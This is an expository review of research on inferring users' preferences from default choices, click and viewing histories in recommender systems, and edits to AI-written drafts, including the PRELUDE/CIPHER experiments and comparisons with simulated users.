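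These figures are upper limits, and the error is smaller if the system considers only mild preferences. With β at 1, a pick from two templates favors a 1-unit preference over indifference by only about 1.5 to 1. With ten templates, a user who values one of them 1 unit more than each of the others picks it with probability 0.23, compared with 0.1 for an indifferent user, so the ratio is 2.3 to 1.

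Counting templates can also mislead if many are nearly the same. Suppose the ten templates are two layouts, each in five colors. An indifferent user picks a given layout half the time and a given color one time in five. The pick is therefore at most 2 to 1 evidence that the user prefers that layout and at most 5 to 1 evidence that they prefer that color. If nine of the ten templates use bullets, choosing one of them is only 1.1 to 1 evidence that the user likes bullets.

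People seem to understand this. In *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, participants tried to learn about a stranger who had chosen one object from each of two sets. They could ask to see only one of the choices. They tended to ask about the larger set, and preferred sets that varied in style to sets that varied only in color.

### How strongly people keep defaults

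*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 datasets, with 73,675 participants, that compared people who had to opt in to something with people who had to opt out of it. Making an option the default increased its uptake by an average of 0.68 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). In yes-or-no choices, the increase averaged about 27 percentage points.

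The effect of defaults varied greatly. Defaults increased uptake by a statistically significant amount in 46 of the datasets, significantly reduced it in two, and had no significant effect in ten. The effect was larger for consumer purchases and smaller for environmental choices. The average is therefore only a rough guide to how often people keep a default template.

People may keep a default because they take it as a recommendation, because it feels like the status quo, or because changing it takes effort. Jachimowicz and colleagues found larger default effects where the first two reasons seemed to play a bigger part. They found no such pattern for effort, but few of the studies they analyzed varied how hard it was to switch. Any of the three can lead a user to keep a template they don't particularly like. For instance, a user who keeps the default because they take it as a recommendation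 has shown trust in whoever set it.

When a system doesn't know whether a user looked at the alternatives, it can allow for the chance that they didn't. Suppose software offers a bulleted template and a prose template, with the bulleted one preselected, and 27% of users keep whatever is preselected while the rest choose for themselves. An indifferent user then keeps the bullets with probability 0.27 + 0.73 × 0.5, or about 0.64. Keeping them therefore favors a strong preference for bullets over indifference by at most 1.6 to 1, compared with 2 to 1 if every user chose for themselves. If 90% of users keep whatever is preselected, the ratio falls to 1.05 to 1.

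Switching away from the default is better evidence of a preference than keeping it. A user who strongly prefers prose is twice as likely to switch as an indifferent user, no matter how many people ignore the choice. The system should therefore discount a kept default heavily but barely discount a switch.

Researchers disagree about how large these effects are, because journals may be more likely to publish positive results. Most of the dispute concerns nudges in general, meaning changes in how options are presented that steer people without removing any option. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected an earlier analysis for this bias. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, the average effect fell from 0.58 to between 0.12 and 0.23 standard deviations, depending on the method, and the evidence for any average effect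 was inconclusive. But *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) argues that a corrected average near zero can hide real positive effects, partly because the models assume true effects are spread symmetrically around the average.

The evidence that defaults work is stronger than the evidence for nudges in general. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) exempt defaults from their skepticism. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no sign that publication bias had inflated their estimate, though they warn that the test they used is unreliable when results vary this much. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives an average of 0.58 for 14 default effects, with a wide interval of 0.17 to 1.00. Software makers can randomly vary which template is preselected for each user and measure how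 much uptake changes, rather than rely on these averages.

A kept default may still be weak evidence of a preference. *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a recent review, reports that a nudge's effect on someone depends on whether they already wanted the option it favors. If that holds for templates, users who keep a default are more likely to like it than users who change it. The 1-to-1 figure applies only when the user would have kept the default whatever they preferred.

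### Bundled features

Even if the system has a record of which templates the user compared, it may not be able to infer what they liked about the one they chose, because a template combines a layout, a color scheme, a tone and a length. Jern and Kemp describe the same problem with boxed lunches in *Decision factors that support preference learning*. If Alice chooses the only box with an eggplant sandwich, and it is also the only box with a cookie, she may have wanted either the sandwich or the cookie.

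Suppose a user picks a blue bulleted template over a grey prose one. The system starts with three equally likely explanations: the user strongly prefers bullets, strongly prefers blue, or is indifferent. Either preference would lead to this pick with probability 1, and indifference would lead to it with probability 0.5. After the pick, the probabilities are 40% for bullets, 40% for blue and 20% for indifference. If the user repeats the same choice, indifference becomes less likely, but bullets and blue remain equally likely.

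A second choice that varies only one feature can separate them. If the system now offers bullets or prose, both in blue, a user who cares only about blue picks bullets half the time, while one who strongly prefers bullets always picks them. If the user picks bullets, the system's beliefs become 57% for bullets, 29% for blue and 14% for indifference. If they pick prose, the system can rule out a strong preference for bullets, and the probability that they care only about blue rises to 67%.

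Testing layout, color, tone and length separately would take at least four such comparisons, and even these could miss preferences that depend on combinations. For example, a user might like bullets in a one-page summary but not in a long report. Jern and Kemp's model has the same limitation because it assumes that an option's value is the sum of the values of its parts.

Jern and Kemp also tested how people interpret bundled choices. They told 160 participants about two people who had each chosen a bag of candy containing brand X, and asked which person liked brand X more. Participants inferred a stronger preference when the chosen bag held fewer other brands, when the person had passed up more candies, and when those candies were all in one bag. They also inferred a stronger preference from three choices than from one. The exponential choice formula predicted the direction of every result.

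Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, extended this to 47 choices. Participants saw the strongest evidence of a preference for candy X when someone chose one piece of it over a bag of four other candies. Choosing a bag of X and three other candies over a single different candy ranked in the bottom third. Almost anyone would choose the larger bag, so that choice is weak evidence about X. Similarly, a user who picks a full-featured template over a nearly empty one gives little evidence about any one feature.

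### Recording what the user saw

The most direct remedy is for software to record, for each choice, which templates appeared on the screen, which ones the user opened, and which one was preselected. But the user may not have noticed every template that appeared. The order of the templates matters too, as it does in recommendation feeds. A template that the user opened and then closed is much more likely to have been one they actually considered.

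The record also lets the system count the options the user rejected. This count is most useful when the rejected templates differ from the chosen one in ways the user cares about. The system must also judge whether the features the user gave up were desirable. When Jern and Kemp repeated their experiment with electric shocks instead of candy, people's inferences changed systematically. With templates, it is often unclear whether a rejected feature was desirable. A user who passes up a template with a cover page and a company logo might have given up two things they like to get the right layout, or they might dislike cover pages.

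When there is no record, Freedman and colleagues suggest that it may be safer to assume a choice set that is too large, because the system is then less likely to leave out the real alternatives and learn the opposite of the truth. In their results, lists with extra options also tended to make the robot less confident. This seems to conflict with the template calculation, where assuming ten options instead of two made the evidence look stronger.

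Both results can hold because they measure different things. Suppose the user saw only two templates, both blue, and picked the one with bullets over the one in prose. With the same three explanations as before, the probabilities should be 50% for bullets, 25% for blue and 25% for indifference. A system that wrongly assumes there were also grey versions of both templates would get 40%, 40% and 20%. These probabilities are more evenly spread, so the system is less confident overall. But it assigns a higher probability to a preference for blue than to indifference, even though every template the user saw was blue.

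The advice to assume a larger choice set is therefore most useful when the system knows the user compared several options but not which ones. It is misleading when the user kept a default without considering alternatives, because adding any alternative to the assumed set makes the system treat keeping the default as evidence of a preference.

If a user uploads their own template, the system can tell that its list of options was incomplete. Freedman and colleagues recommend that a system fall back on safe behavior when a user chooses something not on its list. The system gets no such warning if its list is too long, because everything the user picks will be on it. The researchers also suggest checking the list with the user. For a template, the system could ask whether the user had looked at any others.

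## Viewing and click histories in recommender systems

A recommender system selects the shows, products or posts that each user sees. Many users never rate what they see, so engineers have long inferred people's tastes from what they watch, buy and click. These histories contain far more choices than a folder of documents does. But people often click without much thought, and the system picked most of the options they chose from.

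### Separating preference from confidence

Hu, Koren and Volinsky described an influential early method in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008). They were building a recommender for television shows and had no ratings, only records of what people watched. Let r be the number of times a user has watched a show in full, so that watching 70% of it once counts as 0.7. The method turns r into two numbers:

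p = 1 if r > 0, otherwise 0

c = 1 + αr

Here p is a guess at whether the user likes the show, and c is how much confidence to place in that guess. The researchers found that α = 40 worked well. One full viewing therefore gives p = 1 and c = 41, while a show the user has never watched gets p = 0 and c = 1.

The method treats viewing time as a measure of confidence that the viewer likes a show, because people don't always spend more time on what they like more. Someone may watch their favorite film once and a series they merely like every week. But a single viewing can easily be an accident, as when the viewer falls asleep or leaves the television on after the previous show. Repeated viewing makes such explanations less likely.

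The system then describes each user by a list of numbers, x, and each show by another list of the same length, y, typically between 20 and 200 numbers. Its predicted preference is x · y, the sum of the products of matching numbers. It chooses the lists to minimize

Σ c · (p − x · y)²

over every pair of user and show, plus a penalty that keeps the numbers small. Shows with similar audiences end up with similar lists, so watching one raises the prediction for the others.

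Suppose ten baking shows have identical lists, and a user has watched one of them once and never watched the other nine. Ignoring the penalty and the user's other viewing, the best prediction for each of the ten is the average of p weighted by confidence, which is 41 / (41 + 9) = 0.82. With equal weights, it would be 0.1. If the user had watched only ten minutes of an hour-long show, the confidence-weighted prediction would be 0.46.

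The unwatched shows still lower the prediction, however. With 99 of them instead of nine, the prediction after one full viewing falls to 0.29, even if the user has never heard of most of them.

### Items the user never saw

As with templates, users may not notice every item on the screen, and they look at the top of a list more than the bottom. A common correction splits the probability of a click in two:

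P(click) = P(user notices the item) × P(click, if noticed)

Suppose users notice the first item in a list 90% of the time and the tenth 15% of the time. When they notice an item, they click on it 60% of the time if they like that kind of thing and 5% of the time if they don't. A click then favors liking over not liking by 12 to 1 in either position, because anyone who clicked must have noticed the item. A missing click is much weaker evidence, favoring not liking by about 2.1 to 1 for the first item and 1.1 to 1 for the tenth. If the item never appeared, the ratio is 1 to 1.

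Position also distorts comparisons between items. If the first item gets 90 clicks per 1,000 showings and the tenth gets 30, the first seems three times as appealing. But if users notice the first item 90% of the time and the tenth only 15%, dividing each count by that chance gives 100 and 200, so the tenth is twice as appealing to those who see it. Engineers can estimate these chances by randomly swapping items and measuring how the clicks change. The corrected figures are noisy for low positions because each click there is given a large weight.

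No such correction can help with an item that the system never shows. Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, modeled a platform that offers two items at a time. Everyone likes the popular items, while a few users love the niche ones and the rest dislike them. If those few are rare enough, the platform maximizes engagement, measured by how often users pick anything, by never showing a niche item, so it never learns who would love one.

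An alternative policy starts with one item of each kind and then adapts to the user's choices. For a platform that puts nearly as much weight on the future as on the present, this policy reduced engagement by 0.12% and raised the value users received by 53.4%. Engagement hardly changes because users who love niche items already pick popular ones most of the time. The large gain in value depends on assuming that the rarer these users are, the more each of them values niche items. But Besbes and colleagues also found large losses of value in simulations with other distributions of taste.

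### When more engagement means less value

Even a complete record of what users saw and clicked would not show whether they were glad they did. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

Their model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability m, which the researchers call its "moreishness". After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. While it does, each item is worth v on average, and spending the time elsewhere could have been worth W.

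The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. The impulsive self then keeps the user there for another m/(1 − m), which are worth nothing and cost W each. For a user who visits, the averages are therefore:

items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

The reflective self also decides whether to visit, and stays away if the expected value is negative. The table gives examples with v = 2 and W = 1.

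| Items the reflective self wants | Moreishness (m) | Items per visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | User stays away | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A visit of eight items can be worth 8 or 2 units of value to the user, and the platform cannot tell which from its length. If the platform makes its content steadily more moreish (harder to stop consuming), visits get longer until the user abruptly quits the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that maximizes engagement leaves the user with no net value.

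The same content often appeals to both selves. Suppose the value of each item rises from 2 to 3 as moreishness rises from 0 to 1, and the reflective self still wants five items. The user does best at a moreishness of about 0.55, with visits of about six items. Up to that point, value to the user rises with engagement. But engagement keeps rising until visits reach about 14 items, by which point that value has fallen to zero.

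Engagement can mislead even when users aren't impulsive. A user might watch a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. The researchers show that engagement is a good guide if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

A platform can check whether those conditions hold with small surveys that ask users how long they had wanted to stay, then compare the answers with how long they stayed. It can also check whether satisfaction rises with the length of a visit. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. The number of people who visit is also informative, since in this model the reflective self decides whether to visit.

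### Why behavior alone cannot settle what someone wants

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. This judgment is reasonable, but they could not have derived it from click data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this point in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person as a reward function combined with a "planner", which turns that reward function into behavior, including every bias and mistake. An observer sees only the behavior, and any reward function can explain it if the observer is free to choose the planner. For example, a user who watches videos until two every morning may love videos and choose well, or may want to sleep and choose badly.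 In principle, the user might even hate videos and always do the opposite of what they want.

Evidence from a different environment can resolve some of the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, but not this kind. In Armstrong and Mindermann's analysis, it remains even when the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. The researchers measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function, and some absurd explanations have very short programs. For example, the person might want nothing and act by rote, or might want to do exactly what they do. Either explanation adds very little code to a program that describes the behavior. Reversing a sensible explanation also adds little. If "wants sleep but chooses badly" fits the user, then flipping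 the signs of both the planner and the reward function gives another explanation that fits, in which the user wants the opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People share many of these assumptions, so they often agree about each other's motives.

Critics have replied that the argument would also rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics, since one can always write a "law" that lists everything that happens. They add that a sensible explanation of human behavior may be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate that behavior. This is a fair objection to the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann support only informally and label a conjecture. The objection is weaker against the point about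 flipped signs, because if a program predicts the user's viewing equally well under either explanation, an assistant can't use it to decide whether to recommend another video or suggest going to bed.

A more practical reply is to add a weak assumption and learn the rest. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tested this with simulated people in small grids. Some were shortsighted, while others were overconfident or gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to learn both how these people planned and what they wanted. When the network was first trained to imitate a perfectly rational planner, acting on the rewards it inferred earned 86% of the maximum possible reward on average, compared with 3% without that initial training.

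The network with no starting assumption was nevertheless better at predicting behavior. For simulated people who planned perfectly, it predicted 72% of their moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the network that started by assuming rationality. Yet it had learned almost nothing about what they wanted. If engineers judge a recommender only by how well it predicts clicks, it could fail in the same way without anyone noticing.

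### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

Surveys can provide evidence beyond clicks. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) used them to test the recommender on Twitter, now X. The recommender ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

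Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension hid the algorithm's tweets while it collected them. Participants then viewed the tweets from both sets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

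Users rated the algorithm's tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Its political tweets also expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger, and across all topics its tweets left readers with a worse view of their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, even though users rated its tweets only slightly higher.

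Milli and colleagues built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets, out of about twenty, that the user most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's. But most of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favor of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without showing users more tweets from their own side.

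The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and the study captured only a moment in each person's feed. People may also say in surveys that they want less political anger than they really do. Even so, the contrast between political tweets and tweets overall suggests that a platform should not trust engagement equally for every kind of content. It could use a modest number of survey answers to find the topics where engagement is a poor guide to what users want.

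### Recommenders that change the preferences they measure

Suppose a user with no strong interests gets a feed full of cooking videos, watches some, and after a year enjoys cooking. The viewing history correctly indicates that the user now likes cooking videos, but it doesn't show that the user liked them before the recommender suggested them. A draft can influence the user's edits in a similar way.

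A system that optimizes for long-term engagement has an incentive to cause such changes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. A recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed simulated users with varied tastes toward the same taste. A recommender that optimized only for the next choice had the same effect, but it was weaker.

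The researchers propose estimating such effects before releasing a new recommender. They trained a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender they had never used. They then compared these predictions with "natural" shifts, defined as the changes that would occur if users saw random items. A recommender scores badly if users value its items only because it has changed their tastes. On this measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the shortsighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained to avoid unnatural shifts. These results come from a simulation with an assumed rule for how preferences change, so they do not show how large the effect is on real platforms.

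In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) object to using random items as the standard. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. One author dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and might be grateful to a recommender that brought this about. Someone else may enjoy a film and wish they didn't. A penalty on unnatural shifts would discourage welcome changes along with unwelcome ones.

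Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender show users what it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and ask whether that is right. It could also ask before recommending something likely to change a user's tastes. Asking users seems a better test than comparison with random items, although Ashton and Franklin concede that a system might learn to influence meta-preferences too.

### What it costs users to correct a recommender

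Hu and colleagues showed that their method can calculate how much each program in a user's viewing history contributed to a recommendation. The user could then point out that a guest had watched one of those programs. But platforms rarely receive such direct feedback, so users often try to steer their recommendations with their clicks.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) calculates what it takes for users with inconsistent preferences to align a recommender system with their true interests. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self determines how long they stay with it. In one example, a person wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If the person listens to the singer for longer, the platform will keep playing the singer's songs.

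Suppose that, once the user starts listening, they listen to the singer for ten minutes on average and to calm music for four. If they always accept calm music, the platform gets more listening from it only when they accept the singer less than 40% of the time. Each time they refuse the singer, they give up something they would have enjoyed a little, in return for better recommendations later. Shirali proves that this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead, and they may need to look quite far. The platform steers the others toward whatever keeps them listening longest.

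An extra button can reduce this burden by letting the user signal disinterest without refusing the item, even if pressing it brings the user no direct benefit. The small effort is part of what makes the signal informative, since a user who wanted the singer would have no reason to press the button. Shirali applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A student may benefit from a long conversation, while an engineer may want a quick answer, so a chatbot that treats length as success will serve the engineer badly. These results are theoretical, and Shirali did not test them on real users.

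Users can also affect one another's recommendations, because systems like that of Hu and colleagues learn about each person partly from everyone else. A system that summarizes millions of histories with a limited set of numbers may lose the tastes of a small group and recommend popular items to its members instead. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study what happens when other users deliberately engage with niche items to counteract this. In their survey of 100 users of such platforms, 32 had intentionally engaged with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

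The researchers simulated a campaign of this kind with reading histories from the book site Goodreads. They selected 80% of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular young-adult books, and added a niche book and some older books by niche authors to each reader's history. A small language model trained on the altered histories gave much better recommendations to the readers who wanted those niche books, and its overall accuracy hardly changed. However, the campaign required most mainstream readers to take part. It also increased total engagement, so a platform that optimizes for engagement could benefit from its users' protest against its algorithm.

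Campaigns like this weaken the evidence about what their participants like. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish a person's interest in an item from the interest their clicks show. A reader who adds a novel to support its author has expressed a real preference about what others should see, but a recommender that treats the addition as a sign of personal taste will suggest more books the reader may not want to read.

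## Edits to a draft

When a user edits an assistant's draft, the assistant can compare the draft with the user's version. An edit shows at least one option the user rejected, which a click or a template choice often does not. Edits are also easy to collect, because people make them for their own purposes. In the reward-rational choice model, an edit is a correction, as is a push to a robot's arm. The user presumably prefers the edited text to the draft, but it may still be far from their ideal.

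### The PRELUDE setting

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, describe a setting called PRELUDE, in which an assistant learns from edits over many rounds. In each round, the user supplies a document or some notes, the assistant writes a summary or an email, and the user edits it. The cost of the round is the edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the draft into the user's version. Gao and colleagues count these in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The assistant should minimize

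total cost = Σ Δ(yₜ, yₜ′)

where yₜ is the draft in round t, yₜ′ is the user's version, and Δ is the edit distance between them. A draft that the user leaves alone costs nothing. There is no separate training period, so each edit adds to the total and also gives the assistant something to learn from.

PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives the edits in each round and that a short phrase, such as "bullet points, brief", can describe it. The assistant infers such a description and adds it to the prompt for later drafts. Gao and colleagues avoided fine-tuning, or training the model further, because doing this separately for each of millions of users would be expensive and could undo the effects of safety testing. Users can also read a description and correct it. The researchers urge developers to ask permission before learning from anyone's edits and to let users withdraw it at any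 time.

### One round of CIPHER

CIPHER, the researchers' algorithm for this setting, keeps a record of past documents with the preference description it inferred for each. A user may want different things from a news story and a scientific abstract, so CIPHER relies on records of similar documents. Each round has six steps:

1. **Retrieve.** A small language model converts the new document into a list of numbers, and CIPHER finds the one or five past documents with the most similar lists.
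2. **Combine.** If there are several, the main language model condenses their descriptions into a short phrase with the most common preferences.
3. **Write.** The main model writes a draft with this phrase in its prompt.
4. **Observe.** The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. **Explain.** If the edit distance exceeds a threshold, the main model compares the two versions and infers what the user likes in style and formatting. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
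6. **Store.** CIPHER records the document's list of numbers with the description.

One document in the experiments was a Wikipedia article on Puerto Plata, a province of the Dominican Republic. The simulated user was a language model instructed to act as a person who wanted Wikipedia articles summarized in brief, parallel bullet points. The assistant was not told about this preference or where the article came from.

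Suppose this is the first round. CIPHER has no records to retrieve, so the model writes ordinary paragraphs about the province's beaches, history and capital. The user replaces them with bullet points that give facts such as the location, capital and founding date. This edit is far above the threshold, so the model must explain it. If its explanation is "brief bullet points", CIPHER stores that phrase with the article. When another encyclopedia article arrives, CIPHER should retrieve the record and use bullet points in the first draft.

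The descriptions in the experiments were less tidy. By round 19 of one run, CIPHER's description for a Wikipedia article included bullet points but also a "Narrative Q&A Style". The user wanted questions and answers only for movie reviews, so the Q&A style may have come from the wrong kind of document. By round 197, the description mentioned bullet points and clear subheadings but not the Q&A style.

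The threshold in the fifth step keeps the model from treating a missing edit as evidence that the user has no preference, when the draft may have needed no changes because CIPHER inferred the right one. The prompt for this step also includes an instruction to suggest only preferences that are "widely used". This works like a prior that favors common tastes, making far-fetched explanations less likely but unusual tastes harder to learn.

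### How much editing CIPHER saved

GPT-4 served as both the assistant and the simulated user. As the user, it first judged whether a draft suited the hidden preference, and rewrote the draft only if it did not. The assistant summarized five kinds of document and wrote four kinds of email, each with its own preference. Summaries of news stories, for example, had to be playful tales for young children. The table gives the total edit distance over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs, for the best version of each method.

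| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference for everything, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference for everything, from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits shown as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference known | 6,573 | 1,851 |

CIPHER reduced editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The models are now old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. Even then, GPT-4 could write summaries that needed little editing when it knew the true preference, so most of the remaining editing came from failing to infer it. Gao and colleagues found that the model usually erred when explaining an edit, often missing that the user wanted short sentences or a second-person narrative. Combining descriptions also made them vaguer. If some records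 mentioned a "second-person narrative" and others just a "narrative", the combined phrase often left out the second person.

Inferring too much from a user's edits can be worse than learning nothing. The methods that used one preference for everything made this mistake by treating preferences for particular kinds of document as preferences for all of them. One method inferred a description from the user's first five edits and applied it to every later document. For summaries, this led to 35% more editing than learning nothing. The description could have been accurate for some of those five documents and still wrong for others, since a user who wants news told as a children's story does not want a movie review written that way. Updating the description after every edit still did worse than no learning, so a lack of evidence was not the main problem.

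With emails, a single preference did better than no learning, probably because the simulated user's tastes in emails were less distinctive. In *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) reran the PRELUDE tasks and scored how well drafts matched the hidden preferences, from −2 for a clear contradiction to 2 for a clear match. Drafts written without information about the preferences scored −0.74 for summaries but 0.86 for emails.

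CIPHER's large saving on emails is weaker evidence of learning than it seems. For summaries, its best version retrieved documents of the right kind 76% of the time. For emails, it did so 27% of the time, close to the 25% expected from picking at random among four kinds. The saving can hardly have come from recognizing which kind of email the user was writing. In the rerun by Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, the assistant knew the kind of email. One version of CIPHER cut the average edit from 48 tokens to 12, but its description of the user's preference was closest to the correct one only 3% of the time. An assistant can apparently save a user a lot of editing without working out what the user wants.

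Gao and colleagues also ran a small test with people. Seven evaluators compared pairs of summaries. The majority preferred CIPHER's summary in 73.3% of pairs when the other came from the method that used past edits as examples, but in only 23.7% when the other was written with the true preference. Three people also edited summaries by hand. On average, they left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, with a total edit distance of 211, and 77% of those written with the true preference, with a total edit distance of 98. The researchers had told everyone which style to prefer, so these results suggest that people and GPT-4 roughly agree on whether a text fits a given style, but they do not show that CIPHER can infer a person's own tastes.

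### How a draft influences its editor

The draft affects what the user writes. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues show this with a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. An assistant wrongly infers that the user likes questions and answers, so it writes a summary under four headings, such as "What is a hot dog?" The user wants a style suited to young children, so it simplifies the language and calls the hot dog a "yummy snack", but it keeps the four questions, slightly reworded. When the same user summarizes the article without seeing a draft, it writes two short paragraphs with no questions.

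If the assistant treats the whole edited text as evidence of the user's taste, it will become more confident that the user likes questions and answers, even though the questions came from its own mistake. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark, PLUME, by having the user write each text independently.

The user in the hot-dog example was a language model, but people also anchor on drafts, staying close to what they are given. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (2026) notes that people who correct machine translations may accept flawed text or change it only lightly when they should rewrite it. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026), Baumler, Bao and colleagues had 81 people write some texts alone and edit AI drafts of others. The tasks were ones where personal style mattered to the participants, such as wedding vows and apology letters. The researchers then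 compared the styles using a model trained to recognize authors.

Editing moved the drafts toward each participant's own style, more than toward other participants' styles. But the edited texts were still much closer to AI writing than to what the same people wrote alone. Participants nonetheless rated the edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unaided ones, perhaps because they missed the remaining signs of AI writing or didn't care about them. The comparison between edited and unaided texts is imperfect because participants wrote about different things with and without a draft, and none of the texts was for real use.

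These results suggest that an assistant should learn mainly from what the user changed. Replacing "assistance" with "help" shows something about the user's taste, while the sentences they left alone mostly reflect how the model writes.

### Corrections and untouched drafts

Many edits have nothing to do with taste. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians correct names, medication dosages and test details, and turn long paragraphs into bullet lists or numbered plans. The corrections fix errors, and even the bullet lists might reflect a hospital's rules rather than the clinician's preference. In the study by Baumler and colleagues, participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the AI drafts, although they had supplied the details the drafts were based on.

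One safeguard is to sort edits before learning from them. *DoubleAgents* (2025) describes an assistant that drafts outreach emails and uses a prompt to check whether an edit concerns format or style. If the user only changed a date, the assistant learns nothing. If the user replaced "Best regards" with "Thanks", it records the change and the occasion for the email. Recording the occasion makes it less likely to apply the preference too broadly. But an edit can correct a fact and change the style at once, so a system would ideally sort each change separately.

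How much someone edits depends on their skills as well as their tastes. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants edited scientific abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. On average, participants made fewer edits to the AI-written abstracts than to the human-written ones, but those with doctoral degrees made substantially more. An assistant that measured satisfaction by the amount of editing might conclude that less experienced participants liked its writing more, when they may only have been less able to see its faults.

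An untouched draft is even harder to interpret. Suppose a user leaves an ideal draft alone 95% of the time and a merely acceptable one 60% of the time. An untouched draft then favors "ideal" over "acceptable" by only 1.6 to 1, while an edited one favors "acceptable" by 8 to 1. If the user is in a hurry and leaves 90% of acceptable drafts alone, the first ratio falls to about 1.1 to 1.

CIPHER doesn't make this allowance. Whenever the user makes few or no changes, it stores another copy of the description it used for the draft. When it later combines descriptions, it looks for the most common preferences, so each copy gives its preferences more weight. A wrong guess that the user tolerates may therefore become established, even though the user has never done anything to support it.

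### People compared with simulated users

PRELUDE's main results depend on simulated users who notice every mismatch and rewrite whole texts. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (Gröner and Chiou, 2026) tested whether an assistant learns as much from people's edits. The study ran similar experiments with GPT-4o as the user and with human participants, who edited summaries of Wikipedia articles for a given audience, such as children watching television or busy managers.

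The study compared three assistants. The first learned nothing. The second was given up to five of the user's previous edits as examples. The third used rolling preferences, which keeps a list of inferred preferences and updates it after each edit. Unlike CIPHER, neither learning method searched for similar past documents, because each user had only one audience.

After a single edit, both learning methods did better with simulated users than the assistant that learned nothing, but then they stopped improving. With real users, edits did not get significantly smaller over ten summaries when the assistant learned from examples or learned nothing. They did with rolling preferences, but only eight people were in that group, and all of them seemed to mostly cut sentences, with little or no rephrasing. That method also made participants wait longer for each summary, which may have driven away those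 who put the most effort into the task. Gröner and Chiou therefore doubt that the improvement was real, and conclude that neither method helped people.

Of the 64 people who finished the human study, the researchers excluded 18 for finishing in under five minutes and 16 for leaving the first summary unchanged, which left only 30. The same method improved when those 16 were included. But an untouched draft is hard to interpret. To exclude these people, the researchers had to assume that they weren't trying, when some may have thought the summary was fine.

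People also made different kinds of edits from simulated users. Their final summaries for children averaged 88 tokens, compared with 157 for simulated users. The simulated users' style was more extreme and more consistent, which makes their preferences easier to infer, so they are an easier test for an assistant than people are.

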